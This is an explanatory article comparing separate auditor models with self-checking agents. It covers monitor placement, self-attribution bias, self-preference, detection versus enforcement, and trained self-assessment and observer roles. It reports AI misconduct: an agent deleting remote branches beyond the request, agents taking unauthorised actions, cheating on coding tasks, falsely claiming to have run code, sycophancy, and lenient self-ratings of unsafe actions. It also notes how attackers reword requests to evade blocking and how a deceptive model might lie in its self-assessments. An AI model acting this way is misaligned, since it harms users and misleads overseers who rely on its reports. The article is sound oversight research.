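# Separate auditor models and self-checking agents: how each is retrained, tuned and inspected

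## What separate auditors and self-checks are

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It runs commands on a computer, edits files or sends messages, often for hours at a stretch, and some of these actions do damage. One safeguard is to ask the user to approve each action, but this quickly becomes less effective. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent accept 93% of permission requests, and that people who approve requests all day stop paying close attention to them.

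Developers have handed much of the judging of agents' actions to models. A separate auditor is a model, run apart from the agent, whose only job is to judge the agent's actions. In a self-check, the model that produced an action also judges it, usually in the same conversation. Many designs fall between these two, and how a developer can build and maintain a judge depends on exactly what it shares with the agent.

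### From a request to an action

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents overstepped. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel line of work on a software project. Local branches are stored on the user's own machine, and remote branches are stored on a server that a whole team may use. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match some of them and issued a command to delete those. The user may have meant only the local branches.

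*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how an agent carries out such a command, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex as the example. A language model only turns text into more text, so it cannot delete anything by itself. An ordinary program around it, the harness, runs the command. The harness first assembles the context, which is everything the model reads in a given call: the developer's instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working directory, and the user's message. It then sends the context to the model. The model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed in training, stay the same from one call to the next. As the model processes the context, it computes more numbers, layer by layer. These are called activations, and they are specific to that text. The model uses them to produce its output, one word or part of a word at a time.

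Users normally don't see all of that output. Many current models write hidden reasoning before they answer or act, in this case perhaps a few lines about which branches count as old. In Codex, even the harness receives only a summary and an encrypted copy of the reasoning, so a company that builds its own checks on top of someone else's model may be unable to check the full reasoning. After reasoning, the model writes either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and what to do with it. The harness carries out the tool call, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. This can go on for hundreds of tool calls before the final message.

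Three calls would be enough to clean up the branches. The first produces a harmless command that lists what is on the server. The second produces the deletion command, but the branches still exist until the harness runs it. The third then produces a message reporting that the cleanup is done.

A check can run at several points along this path. It can examine a tool's result before the agent reads it, which is where Anthropic looks for prompt injection (instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page). That check would not have helped here, because a list of branch names contains no attack. A check can also run after the agent writes a tool call but before the call executes, which is the last chance to save the branches. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier at this point, built to catch models that try to break out of a testing environment.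 It blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a human.

A check can also run on the finished transcript. It is then too late to prevent damage, but it may alert the team soon enough to recover deleted branches from someone's copy, and it doesn't need to be fast. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists asynchronous monitoring under a separate heading from blocking measures, such as sandboxes, code reviews and classifiers.

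### Six arrangements

Suppose the harness has paused the deletion command and a judge must decide whether it runs. Six arrangements for making this decision are in use or under study, and they differ in what the judge shares with the agent.

| Arrangement | Weights | Context | Hidden reasoning | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating in the same turn | Same | Same | Shared | Same |
| Follow-up question in the next turn | Same | Same, plus the question | Shared if the system keeps it | Same |
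| Same weights in a fresh context | Same | Only what the developer pastes in | Usually absent | Same |
| Observer role | Same | Same, plus the question | Shared if the system keeps it | Its own, on shared weights |
| Activation probe | Its own, very few | None as text; reads the agent's activations | Only as it affects the activations | Its own |
| Different model | Its own | Only what the developer sends | Only if the developer sends it | Its own |

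The simplest self-check is to have the agent rate its own actions as it works. Its instructions tell it to follow every command with a risk score from 0 to 10, so a single response can contain a command that deletes remote branches and, on the next line, a risk score of 2. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) calls this format "same turn". The same model acts and scores, and the reasoning that led it to delete the branches is still in its context when it writes the score.

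With a follow-up question, the harness waits until the agent has finished its response, then prompts it in the next turn to assess how risky that command was. The model's context still contains the whole conversation, including the command as its own earlier output, though the hidden reasoning may be gone because some systems remove it. The question takes little extra compute, because the servers have stored the results of processing the conversation and only need to process the question and generate a short answer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of this form that Anthropic uses in production. After each response from its model Claude, the system appends a short instruction, and the model returns a short assessment: whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a human should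 look, whether the model refused, and one sentence of explanation. This check mainly targets misuse by the user, which is somewhat different from catching an agent's own mistakes.

The same model can also judge in a fresh context. The harness opens a new conversation, pastes in the user's request and the command, and asks about them as it would about anyone's work. This is still a self-check in the sense that the weights are the same, but in most other respects it works like an outside auditor. Khullar and colleagues use it as the neutral baseline for measuring the same-turn and next-turn formats. The idea goes back at least to *LLM Self Defense* (2023), which filtered a model's answers by asking a second model, which could be another instance of the first, whether the text was harmful.

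Training separates an observer role from the agent. Chat models learn from transcripts in which markers show who is speaking, typically the system, the user or the assistant. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds another speaker, the observer, which answers questions about the assistant in the third person. When someone asks it about the deletion, it uses the agent's weights, the full conversation and the activations from that conversation. But its training rewarded only accurate answers about the agent, and its answers stay out of the agent's context.

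An activation probe is a small classifier, sometimes little more than a weighted sum, that scores the activations from one or more of the agent's layers rather than reading text. A developer makes one by recording activations during harmful and harmless behaviour and fitting the classifier to tell them apart. The developer also chooses which layers to read. *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025), which deals with leaks of private data, attaches its monitor about 80% of the way through the layers. The probe has its own weights and training, but it is useless without the agent because the activations it reads have meaning only inside that model. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a customer who rents the model over the internet normally lacks. A related tool, the activation oracle, is a full language model that answers questions in words about another model's activations.

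The plainest case of a separate auditor is a different model. It receives only what the developer sends it, which might be the entire transcript or just the user's words and the command. An auditor that does not get the agent's reasoning is called "reasoning-blind". *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate reviewer for Codex, and Claude Code's auto mode has a similar design. According to the two companies, the Codex reviewer runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Code's runs on Sonnet 4.6. If the agent runs on the same model as its auditor, the auditor is less separate, because it is the same weights in a fresh context. Even two different models from one company have probably learned from much of the same data.

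### Counting the mistakes

A judge can go wrong in two directions. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through (many papers write "false negative rate"). Most judges produce a score, and the developer picks a threshold, the score above which the harness blocks an action or sends it for review. To take some invented numbers, suppose an agent carries out 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and the developer sets the threshold at 5 out of 10:

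| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless actions | 49 | 931 | 980 |

The miss rate is 4 out of 20, or 20%, and the false positive rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%. Because harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones, 49 of the 65 alarms are false even at this 5% rate. Lowering the threshold to 3 might cut the misses from 4 to 1 (a 5% miss rate) and raise the false alarms from 49 to 196 (a 20% false positive rate). Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful a lost branch is and how disruptive an interruption is, which the judge's scores don't measure.

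Researchers often use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare judges before anyone has chosen a threshold. The curve plots the share of harmful actions caught against the share of harmless ones flagged as the threshold moves. AUROC is the chance that the judge scores a random harmful action above a random harmless one. If two harmful actions score 9 and 6, and three harmless ones score 7, 3 and 2, the harmful action scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 6 and 7), so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

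AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so it can stay the same when a judge, such as a self-check, becomes equally lenient toward every action. If all five scores fall by 2 points, the ranking and the AUROC don't change, but with the threshold still at 5, the harmful action that used to score 6 now scores 4 and goes through. If the leniency falls mostly on harmful actions, the AUROC drops as well.

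### Where the designs came from

Self-critique began mainly as a way to get better answers. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model draft an answer, criticise it and revise it, with no extra training. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks, but the gains in mathematics were close to zero, and ChatGPT's feedback on its own mathematical work was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) extended the loop to agents, which wrote a reflection after each failed attempt and kept it in memory for the next. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) still lists Self-Refine as a way to spend more computation on an answer, and *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) builds a Reflexion agent. For oversight, however, researchers now tend to train a model to report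 on itself, for instance by rewarding it for confessing misbehaviour, rather than only prompting it as the 2023 systems did.

Separate auditors developed from guard models such as *Llama Guard* (2023), a language model that screens a conversation's inputs and outputs. General-purpose models given a narrow task have largely replaced these guard models. The classifiers described in Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* are Claude models with a special prompt or some extra fine-tuning. Several can run alongside one conversation, each checking for a particular kind of harm. In coding agents, these models now judge commands as well as text.

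### What a developer can retrain, tune and inspect

If the judge wrongly approved the deletion, the developer can retrain it without changing the agent, provided the judge is a different model or a probe. When the agent rates itself, any change to the weights that makes the scores stricter may also change how the agent writes code. The observer falls in between, since it has its own training examples but shares its weights with the agent, and its developers had to add further training to keep the agent's behaviour steady.

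Tuning means adjusting the judge without changing any weights. Developers can adjust the threshold in every arrangement that yields a score. All of them except the probe can also follow a written policy, which sets out in ordinary language the rules the judge has to apply. A developer could add a line saying that a vague request to tidy up does not authorise deleting anything on a shared server. Only the judge reads that line in a separate call, but in a same-turn self-rating the agent also reads it before acting. That may well be an improvement, but it makes it hard to tell whether the judging or the behaviour got better.

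The clearest practical advantage of a separate call is that it is easier to inspect. It leaves a record of the input, the policy applied and the verdict. Trębacz and colleagues say they kept the decision in its own model call partly because this makes the policy easier to evaluate, monitor and improve. An outside tester can give such an auditor the same branch deletion a hundred times with the wording changed. A same-turn self-rating is much harder to test this way, because it exists only where the model has just written the command itself. With reasoning models, Khullar and colleagues could not insert a ready-made action into the model's turn and ask for a rating, partly because the companies' interfaces do not allow it and partly because the model's reasoning about the action would no longer have matched its reasoning about the score.

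## How models misjudge their own actions

Khullar and colleagues found that a model often rates an action as safer or more correct when the layout of the conversation implies that the model itself produced it. They call this self-attribution bias. It makes the difficulty of testing a same-turn self-rating a more serious problem.

### One action, three positions

Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. The models rated actions on a ten-point scale in the same turn as the action, in the next turn, and in a fresh context where the action appeared in a user's message. The action stayed the same, so any change in its score had to come from where it appeared.

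The code-correctness tasks came from real bug reports in open-source projects. A model wrote a patch (a proposed change to the code) and rated how likely it was to be correct, and the project's own tests then determined whether it was. The researchers picked bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, to get many patches that were plausible but wrong. For code risk, they collected patches with security holes and asked the models how dangerous each one was and whether to approve it. The computer-use tasks involved sorting email, following links and handling confidential documents.

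On code correctness, the judge separated working patches from broken ones with an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the next turn and 0.89 in the same turn. This means it ranked a broken patch above a working one in about 1 pair out of 100 in the fresh context and about 11 out of 100 in the same turn. These numbers seem to come from a single comparison on patches that GPT-5 wrote, not from an average over the ten models. In that comparison, GPT-5 inflated the scores of its broken patches more than those of its working ones, which made the ranking less accurate too.

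The effect on approvals was larger. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when it judged the patch as its own earlier work as when it judged it in a fresh context. Every patch in that set was unsafe, so the result doesn't show whether the model would also reject more good patches in a fresh context.

In the email tasks, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the leak appeared in the conversation as its own action. No sensible threshold would catch a leak scored at 0. Equally large swings in the opposite direction also occurred, but they were five to ten times rarer.

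Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do in the code-risk task and saw no consistent change in the bias. In some cases the bias weakened as the reasoning grew longer, but they suspect this was simply because the extra text made the exchange less like the one in which the model wrote the code.

### Why ordinary tests miss the bias

Telling a model that it wrote a patch seems to have little effect on how leniently it scores the patch. When Khullar and colleagues kept the patch in a user's message and changed only the stated author ("you", "another model" or none), a model's average score typically moved by less than half a point out of ten. Moving the patch into the model's own turn had a much bigger effect. Stated authorship may matter more in other settings, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that such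 labels can sway judges in both directions.

The bias depends on authorship as well as position, and is strongest when the model really did write the action. Khullar and colleagues tested many pairings of writer and judge, pasting the writer's patch into the conversation as if it were the judge's earlier output. Scores were inflated mostly when the writer and judge were the same model. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in formats that attributed them to Sonnet, AUROC stayed at 0.99.

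A developer can miss this problem because the usual way to test a judge is to run it on a fixed set of examples with known answers. Such a set is easy to reuse and lets the developer compare several judges, but its examples come from people or other models, so the test is off-policy. A self-check could score 0.99 on that test and then 0.89 in deployment, where the model has just written every action it judges. The developer would probably also pick the wrong threshold. An on-policy test avoids this but takes more work, because the agent has to act first and then someone has to establish whether the action was good. For patches, the project's tests do that. Most other agent actions have no such answer key, and code correctness was the only task in the study that had one.

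The pattern has exceptions. Scores still shifted on a set of 200 fixed computer-use scenarios, even though the judging models had produced none of them. On fixed essays about ethical dilemmas, seven of the ten models gave harsher ratings when the essay was presented as their own, including Gemma 3 27B, whose ratings moved by 2.4 points. So a developer can't correct for the bias by subtracting a constant from every self-rating.

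Khullar and colleagues also tested short exchanges, not sessions with hundreds of tool calls, and they had few cases in which a model did something seriously wrong on its own. The size of the bias in everyday use of a coding agent is therefore still unknown. The bias isn't evidence of collusion. Two copies of a model that deliberately covered for each other would produce similarly lenient scores, but the bias appeared in models that are very unlikely to be doing that.

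### The self-correction blind spot

Research on how models correct mistakes partly explains why position matters. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 open models on the same errors in two positions. An error, such as "the answer is 3" after the question of what 1 + 1 is, appeared either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. Models tended to correct the error when it was in the user's message but not when it was in their own reply.

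Tsui measures the gap as follows:

blind spot = 1 − (share of right final answers after the model's "own" error ÷ share of right final answers after the user's error)

As a hypothetical example, a model might reach the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 28% when the error is in its own reply. Its blind spot would be 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The measured average across the 14 models was 64.5%. The models could correct the same error in a user's message, so they did not lack the knowledge to correct it in their own replies.

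The cause seems to lie largely in training. Most of the example conversations that developers use to train ordinary chat models contain polished answers, and Tsui found that the typical example has no words like "wait" or "however" that mark a change of mind. The typical example had 30 such words in one collection of reasoning examples and 170 in another. Training one small model on 5,306 examples that included corrections cut its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without any training, cut the blind spot by 89% on average.

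Tsui found little or no blind spot in reasoning models, while Khullar and colleagues found that longer reasoning leaves self-attribution bias in place. These findings are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Tsui tested whether a model repairs a planted error while it is still working towards an answer, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked for a score on finished work. A model could be good at backtracking and still score its own finished work too generously.

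The 64.5% also doesn't estimate how often models overlook their mistakes in practice. When models made errors naturally and didn't correct them, Tsui could show only that they caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them once the same errors came from an outside source. The models may have been unable to recognise the rest, whatever their source.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, took a wrong claim from an agent's own reasoning, presented it again verbatim as a user's message, a tool's result or a stored memory, and asked the agent to check its work. The rate at which the agent explicitly rejected the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points, with significant gains in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. On logic puzzles, Llama 3.3 70B's rejection rate rose from 0% to 93% when the claim came back as a user's message. It hardly helped to repeat the claim inside the agent's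 own reasoning or to warn the agent that its earlier thoughts might contain errors.

Each combination had only 30 problems, and Chen and colleagues chose problems on which the agent had already failed to correct itself, so the exact sizes shouldn't carry much weight. The way the agent failed is more useful for oversight. It had often worked out the right answer silently but never mentioned the mistake. Someone who only wants the answer may not mind, but this silence means that nobody is alerted to the mistake.

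These results suggest that a second call to the same model may be worth having even though it adds no new knowledge. *Supervising Ralph Wiggum* (2026), an engineering study, offers some support. It compares three ways of having Gemini 3.1 Pro design a battery pack with as much capacity as possible. The first was a plain "Ralph Wiggum loop", in which an agent keeps attempting a task until it succeeds. In the second, the designer also had instructions to monitor and review its own progress. In the third, the Co-Regulation Design Agentic Loop (CRDAL), a separate agent running on the same model reviewed the progress and suggested what to try next.

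| System | Mean capacity (ampere-hours) | Mean design steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 49.3 | 14.9 |
| Self-review | 54.1 | 18.8 |
| Separate reviewer (CRDAL) | 70.9 | 19.6 |

Each system had 30 runs. The difference between self-review and the plain loop was small enough to be chance, although the abstract counts self-review as an improvement. The separate reviewer's lead over self-review was much too large to be chance, and extra attempts don't explain it, because the two systems took about the same number of steps. Designers working alone tended to settle on packs with fewer cells. More than half of the final designs under CRDAL had over 3,024 cells, compared with 6 of 29 under self-review. The researchers suggest that the reviewer's comments may have worked as a fresh reminder at every step.

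The study covers one design problem and one model, and it measures battery capacity rather than harm. A reviewer that proposes better ideas also has a different job from an auditor that decides whether a command may run. Still, the study compares self-monitoring with outside monitoring fairly directly, with both using the same weights.

### What a fresh context leaves in place

A judge may also favour its own answer over someone else's, which is called self-preference. Researchers test for self-attribution bias by moving one action to a different place in the conversation, whereas self-preference concerns the content of the text. Self-preference is normally measured in a fresh context, so using a fresh context can't remove it.

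Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to stop models from favoring their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced this bias by only about 8%.

A model that often writes the better answer should often choose it, so many measurements of self-preference may count correct judgments as bias. Later studies therefore looked only at cases in which the model's own answer was wrong or worse. But a model that couldn't answer a question may also be unable to grade answers to it, and will sometimes pick the wrong one no matter who wrote it.

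*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separates self-preference from a judge's general tendency to favour poor answers. Where a judge's own answer was wrong or worse, the researchers replaced it with another model's similarly poor answer to the same question as a control, then asked the judge again. They counted only the extra support the judge gave its own answer as self-preference. When they reran four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons in all, just 10.4% of the measured bias exceeded the control. In news summarisation, GPT-4 favoured its own weaker summaries less than those of other models.

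Some bias remains after the control, and it tends to be larger in larger models. On a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62% chance of being the better one, and the control explained all but 19 percentage points of that. Asking the judges to reason step by step before voting had no reliable effect.

Judges also favour answers from their own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge one another's answers, with no model judging its own. Qwen's answers were the strongest, so the Qwen judge and other judges alike preferred them. To separate bias from quality, they compared the support that different judges gave the same answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, a lift of 7.6 points. All four families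 showed such a lift, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and taking human ratings of the answers into account did not shrink the effect.

Familiarity probably explains part of this favouritism. A language model assigns a probability to every word it reads, and the judge assigned about twice as much probability to words from models in its own family as to words from other families. Once Awuni and colleagues took this into account, the family effect shrank by 61%. This statistical association doesn't prove that familiar wording causes the favouritism. If it does, replacing a self-check with a smaller model from the same developer would leave some of the bias in place.

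The remedies are therefore different:

| Problem | Does a fresh context help? | Does a different model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attribution bias | Yes, this is the main remedy | Yes, but it isn't necessary |
| Self-correction blind spot | Yes, if the error arrives as outside material | Yes, but it isn't necessary |
| Self-preference | No | Yes |
| Family bias | No | Only if it comes from another family |
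| Too little skill at the task | No | Only if it is better at the task |

The evidence for the self-preference and family rows comes from judges that compared or ranked answers to questions. An auditor usually sees one command and has to decide whether it may run, with no alternative to compare it with. Familiar wording could make the command look safer too, but these studies didn't test that. For a developer who can make only one change, moving the self-check to a fresh context has stronger support, because Khullar and colleagues measured its effect on agents' actions.

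### Noticing a problem and stopping

A dangerous command can still run after a judge recognises it as dangerous. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026) therefore separates two probabilities that a single failure rate combines. The probability of detection, p_d, is the chance that the judge flags a harmful action. The probability of enforcement, p_e, is the chance that the system halts after the judge flags the action. If nothing else blocks the action, the system stops it with probability p_d × p_e.

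Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful commands, but the harness halts on only one flag in ten. The system then stops 9% of harmful commands. Improving the judge's detection rate to 99% would raise this to 9.9%, while keeping the old judge and halting on every flag would raise it to 90%.

Wang examined five common frameworks for building agents, including Reflexion, and reports that all of them record the judge's warning and continue. That is understandable in tools where self-critique was designed to improve answers. When Wang made a flag stop the run, without changing the judge, the share of runs that ended in harm fell from 48% to 11%. The halt worked less well where the program couldn't parse the judge's verdict. The 48% is hard to reconcile with Wang's claim that enforcement was close to zero before the change, since almost every harmful action should then have gone through. Something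 else must have stopped many of them, and the formula doesn't account for it.

Self-checks are further complicated because the model that notices a problem may also decide whether to continue. The October 2026 version of *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) withdraws the most striking evidence that a model can notice a problem and continue anyway. The paper originally reported that GPT-4.1-mini identified an untrustworthy instruction to delete files in nearly every trial and deleted them anyway, but a keyword search had counted phrases such as "there is no indication that this is a fabricated authority claim" as detections.

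In a new run with ten models and complete records, Leong counted 509 deletions that followed a request to reflect first. Two judge models agreed that the agent had expressed doubt in 25 of those cases, though many of these repeated the same text. So models sometimes express doubt and act anyway, but this was uncommon in these tests.

The wording of the request to reflect mattered far more. With one version, GPT-4.1-mini expressed doubt in 141 of 150 trials and deleted files in 6. A longer version listed what to look for, asked whether the claims seemed authentic or fabricated, and told the model to proceed with the user's request afterwards. In all 150 trials with that version, the model expressed no doubt and deleted files. A developer who edits a self-check's prompt may therefore change both how often the agent notices a problem and how often it stops.

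Agents can also fix ordinary mistakes without clearly showing that they noticed them. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recordings of agents using websites and desktop programs and marked 1,403 errors, such as typing into the wrong field. The agents recovered from 725 of them, or 52%, without outside help. In 553 of these recoveries the agent visibly recognised the error, and in the other 172 it showed no clear sign of having noticed. Duan and colleagues conclude that outside help should go first to the errors an agent is unlikely to fix alone. That makes sense for a wrong field, which an agent can clear and fill in again, but a deleted remote branch may be impossible to restore.

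Ordinary code can guarantee part of the halt. Leong also tested a program outside the model that checked every deletion against a signed permission. Over 1,350 sandbox trials, no file outside the permitted area was deleted, as a fixed rule should ensure. The program did not assess whether a permitted deletion was a good idea, and in 31 of 42 trials that probed this gap, deletions inside the permitted area went ahead. An agent with permission to delete branches on the team's server would pass the same check, so a judge is still needed to decide whether the user wanted those branches deleted.

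## What a self-check can see that an outsider cannot

Despite its biases, the agent's own model has two advantages as a judge of the branch deletion. It has just processed the whole conversation, so it can answer a question about it with little extra computation, while an outside auditor has to process the whole conversation first. It may also have information that no outsider can get from the text. A transcript shows which command the agent issued, but not whether it would have issued the same command if the user had sounded less impatient. That depends on the computation that produced the command, and the agent's model still has the results available when questioned. Researchers call this privileged access. The evidence that self-checking saves computation is strong, while the evidence for privileged access is promising but has gaps.

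### A question after every response

Self-assessment, the check Zhang and colleagues built for Anthropic, relies on its low cost. An instruction like "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation" follows each of Claude's responses.

A self-check takes little compute because the agent's model can reuse its earlier computation. For each token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes sets of numbers called keys and values, which it uses again whenever it produces a later token. The servers store these numbers in the KV cache. A token's keys and values depend only on the text up to that token, so adding an instruction at the end leaves the whole cache valid. If a coding session has reached 50,000 tokens, a self-check with a 40-token instruction and a 10-token assessment requires the agent's model to process only 50 new tokens. An outside auditor can't use the cache, because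 its weights would have produced different numbers. It has to process all 50,000 tokens, plus its written policy.

According to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a column from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, self-assessment in Anthropic's production traffic adds less than 2% to the computation needed to run Claude, whereas some dedicated safety models use almost a quarter of a system's computing power. The column puts the self-assessment output at about ten tokens. That is too short for the one-sentence explanation that Zhang and colleagues describe, so the system presumably generates the explanation separately or only for some conversations.

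Claude can work from such a short instruction because it has already been trained in what to look for. According to 凤凰网, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, worked through the full safety rules and wrote example assessments. Anthropic trained Claude to reproduce them, computing the training signal only from the assessment, not from the user's messages or Claude's ordinary answers, so that Claude would learn to assess harmful conversations without also learning to take part in them. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for valid formatting, for the correct verdict, category, subcategory and refusal status, and for a priority score close to the stronger model's.

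Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 with a stronger classifier. At a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the classifier had marked as possibly harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the classifier, so they don't reflect harm that both methods miss. If self-assessment correctly flagged a conversation that the classifier had missed, that would presumably count as a false positive. The test can therefore show that a self-check comes close to an outside classifier that uses more compute, but not that it detects harm the classifier misses.

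Self-assessment also improves as the model does. 凤凰网 reports that in a test of four models of different sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false positive rate. The 96% is well above Fable 5's 78%, so the two tests probably used different conversations. A developer who upgrades the agent also improves its self-assessment, but has to upgrade a separate auditor independently.

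What Claude learned also seems to carry over to new kinds of harm. Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data and tested Claude on the missing category. The share of cases it caught hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% to 90% or higher. That would be hard for a small probe fitted to labelled examples of particular harms.

Zhang and colleagues say that since June 2026 the check has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. According to 凤凰网, one customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and in September the check led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code to automate romance scams. Privileged access isn't needed to explain these finds, because a check that uses little enough compute to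 run after every response may simply cover more conversations.

Self-assessment has also recorded Claude taking actions that users had not authorised, the same kind of mistake as the branch deletion. 凤凰网 gives no count or miss rate for these cases, so it's unclear how well a check trained mainly on user misuse catches an agent's own mistakes.

Anthropic runs the check in the background instead of using it to block responses. When the company tried blocking, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because an attacker who sees a refusal learns what triggered it and can reword the request. A background check doesn't give attackers that hint. Each night the system groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with several serious flags in one day to the safety team. Grouping also makes false alarms less of a problem, since a cluster of serious flags is much more meaningful than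 a single flag on a busy account.

A nightly review would come too late to save the deleted branches. An agent that misread "old branches" isn't trying to get past the check, so the argument against blocking is weaker for honest mistakes than for attacks. Self-assessment might do better as a block on such mistakes, but the reported figures don't cover that use.

凤凰网 lists two limits. Claude learned to assess conversations from a stronger model and inherits that model's blind spots. A future model that had learned to deceive people in its answers could also lie in its assessments.

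### A role trained to be accurate

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* is about the model's own conduct, and about cases where the text reveals little. In one test case, a user says they were wrong not to tip on a takeaway order and asks what the assistant thinks. The assistant agrees in one word. When the researchers asked the same question without the user's opinion, the assistant disagreed in 14 of 15 samples. The one-word reply shows no sign that the user's opinion changed the answer.

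To train an observer that notices such things, the researchers needed questions about the assistant with known answers. They got the answers by running the assistant, an open model called Qwen3.6-27B, and recording what it did. The first stage of training used about 50,000 examples of two kinds:

- **Prediction:** The researchers sampled five replies to a prompt, and another model wrote questions whose answers held for at least four of the five. The observer saw only the prompt and had to say, for instance, what phrase the assistant would open with.
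- **Hidden traits:** The researchers told the assistant to adopt a trait, such as the tone of a disappointed museum educator, and then deleted that instruction from the record. The observer saw the prompt and the reply and had to answer questions about the assistant's behaviour.

The labels were somewhat noisy. In about 15% of the hidden-trait examples, the "correct" answer quoted a different reply from the one the observer was looking at.

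In the second stage, reinforcement learning taught the observer to reason before answering. One task was to estimate how often a behaviour would occur if someone changed the prompt in a particular way. The researchers made the change, sampled ten replies and compared the observer's estimate p with the measured rate y:

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

If the behaviour occurred in 2 of the 10 replies, an estimate of 30% would score 0.99 and an estimate of 90% would score 0.51 (ignoring a small correction to y). Making the assistant look good does not in itself raise the observer's score. In the other task, the observer picked the assistant's likely behaviour from a list. The wrong options came from four other models' replies to the same prompt, so knowing how chatbots generally behave was not enough to identify the right one.

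The researchers then tested the observer on five tasks it had not trained on. These covered yielding to users' opinions (sycophancy), giving wrong answers to users who state a harmful purpose, cheating on coding tasks, making false claims such as having run code or being human, and changing numerical estimates because of an irrelevant stake, such as a donation to a bad cause.

| Judge | Mean AUROC |
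|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant given the same kind of training, with no separate role | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained on general examples of honesty | 0.864 |
| Outside model (GLM-5.3) reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Assistant's own weights reading the transcript in a fresh context | 0.793 |
| Plain follow-up question to the assistant | 0.776 |

The observer's lead was largest on sycophancy and on the shifted estimates, where the transcript contains little evidence. On false claims about running code or being human, GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 and the observer 0.984. When a chat model with no tools reports timings from a benchmark it claims to have run, an outsider can tell from the text just as well that the claim is false.

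These scores come from judges that answered without reasoning. The researchers started each judge's answer and compared the probabilities it gave to possible next words, such as "yes" and "no". When the judges reasoned first and then stated a percentage, the observer scored 0.823 and GLM-5.3 scored 0.822. The researchers suspect that the answer format explains most of the observer's drop, because a stated percentage is coarser than the underlying probabilities. They may be right, but many deployed judges give their verdicts in words, and the observer had no advantage in accuracy in that format. It probably used less compute, though, because its reasoning averaged about 1,700 tokens by the end of training, while GLM-5.3, a much larger model, used about 6,100 per judgement on one of the tasks.

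The study tested one assistant, mostly on short chats. The cheating task comes closest to an auditor's job, because the judge had to decide whether a proposed tool call should run, but it had only 20 cheating calls and 20 legitimate ones. The observer's score of 0.985 on this task means it misranked about 6 of the 400 possible pairs of one cheating and one legitimate call, so a few different calls could have changed the score noticeably. The study also didn't test models trained to pursue a hidden goal, so the worry that a deceptive model would lie in its own assessment applies to the observer too.

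### Privileged access or just practice?

To test whether the observer did well simply because it had trained on 50,000 questions about this assistant, the researchers trained two larger outside models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, on the same data. Both scored lower than the observer, with means of 0.684 and 0.647. The researchers take this as evidence that the observer benefits from sharing the assistant's weights.

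The scores on the separate tasks make this less convincing. (The best run for Inkling-Small in the paper's appendix averages 0.663, slightly below the figure in the main text.)

| Task | Observer | Inkling-Small | Nemotron 3 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.863 | 0.615 | 0.607 |
| Wrong answers under a harmful purpose | 0.814 | 0.851 | 0.647 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 0.985 | 0.550 | 0.775 |
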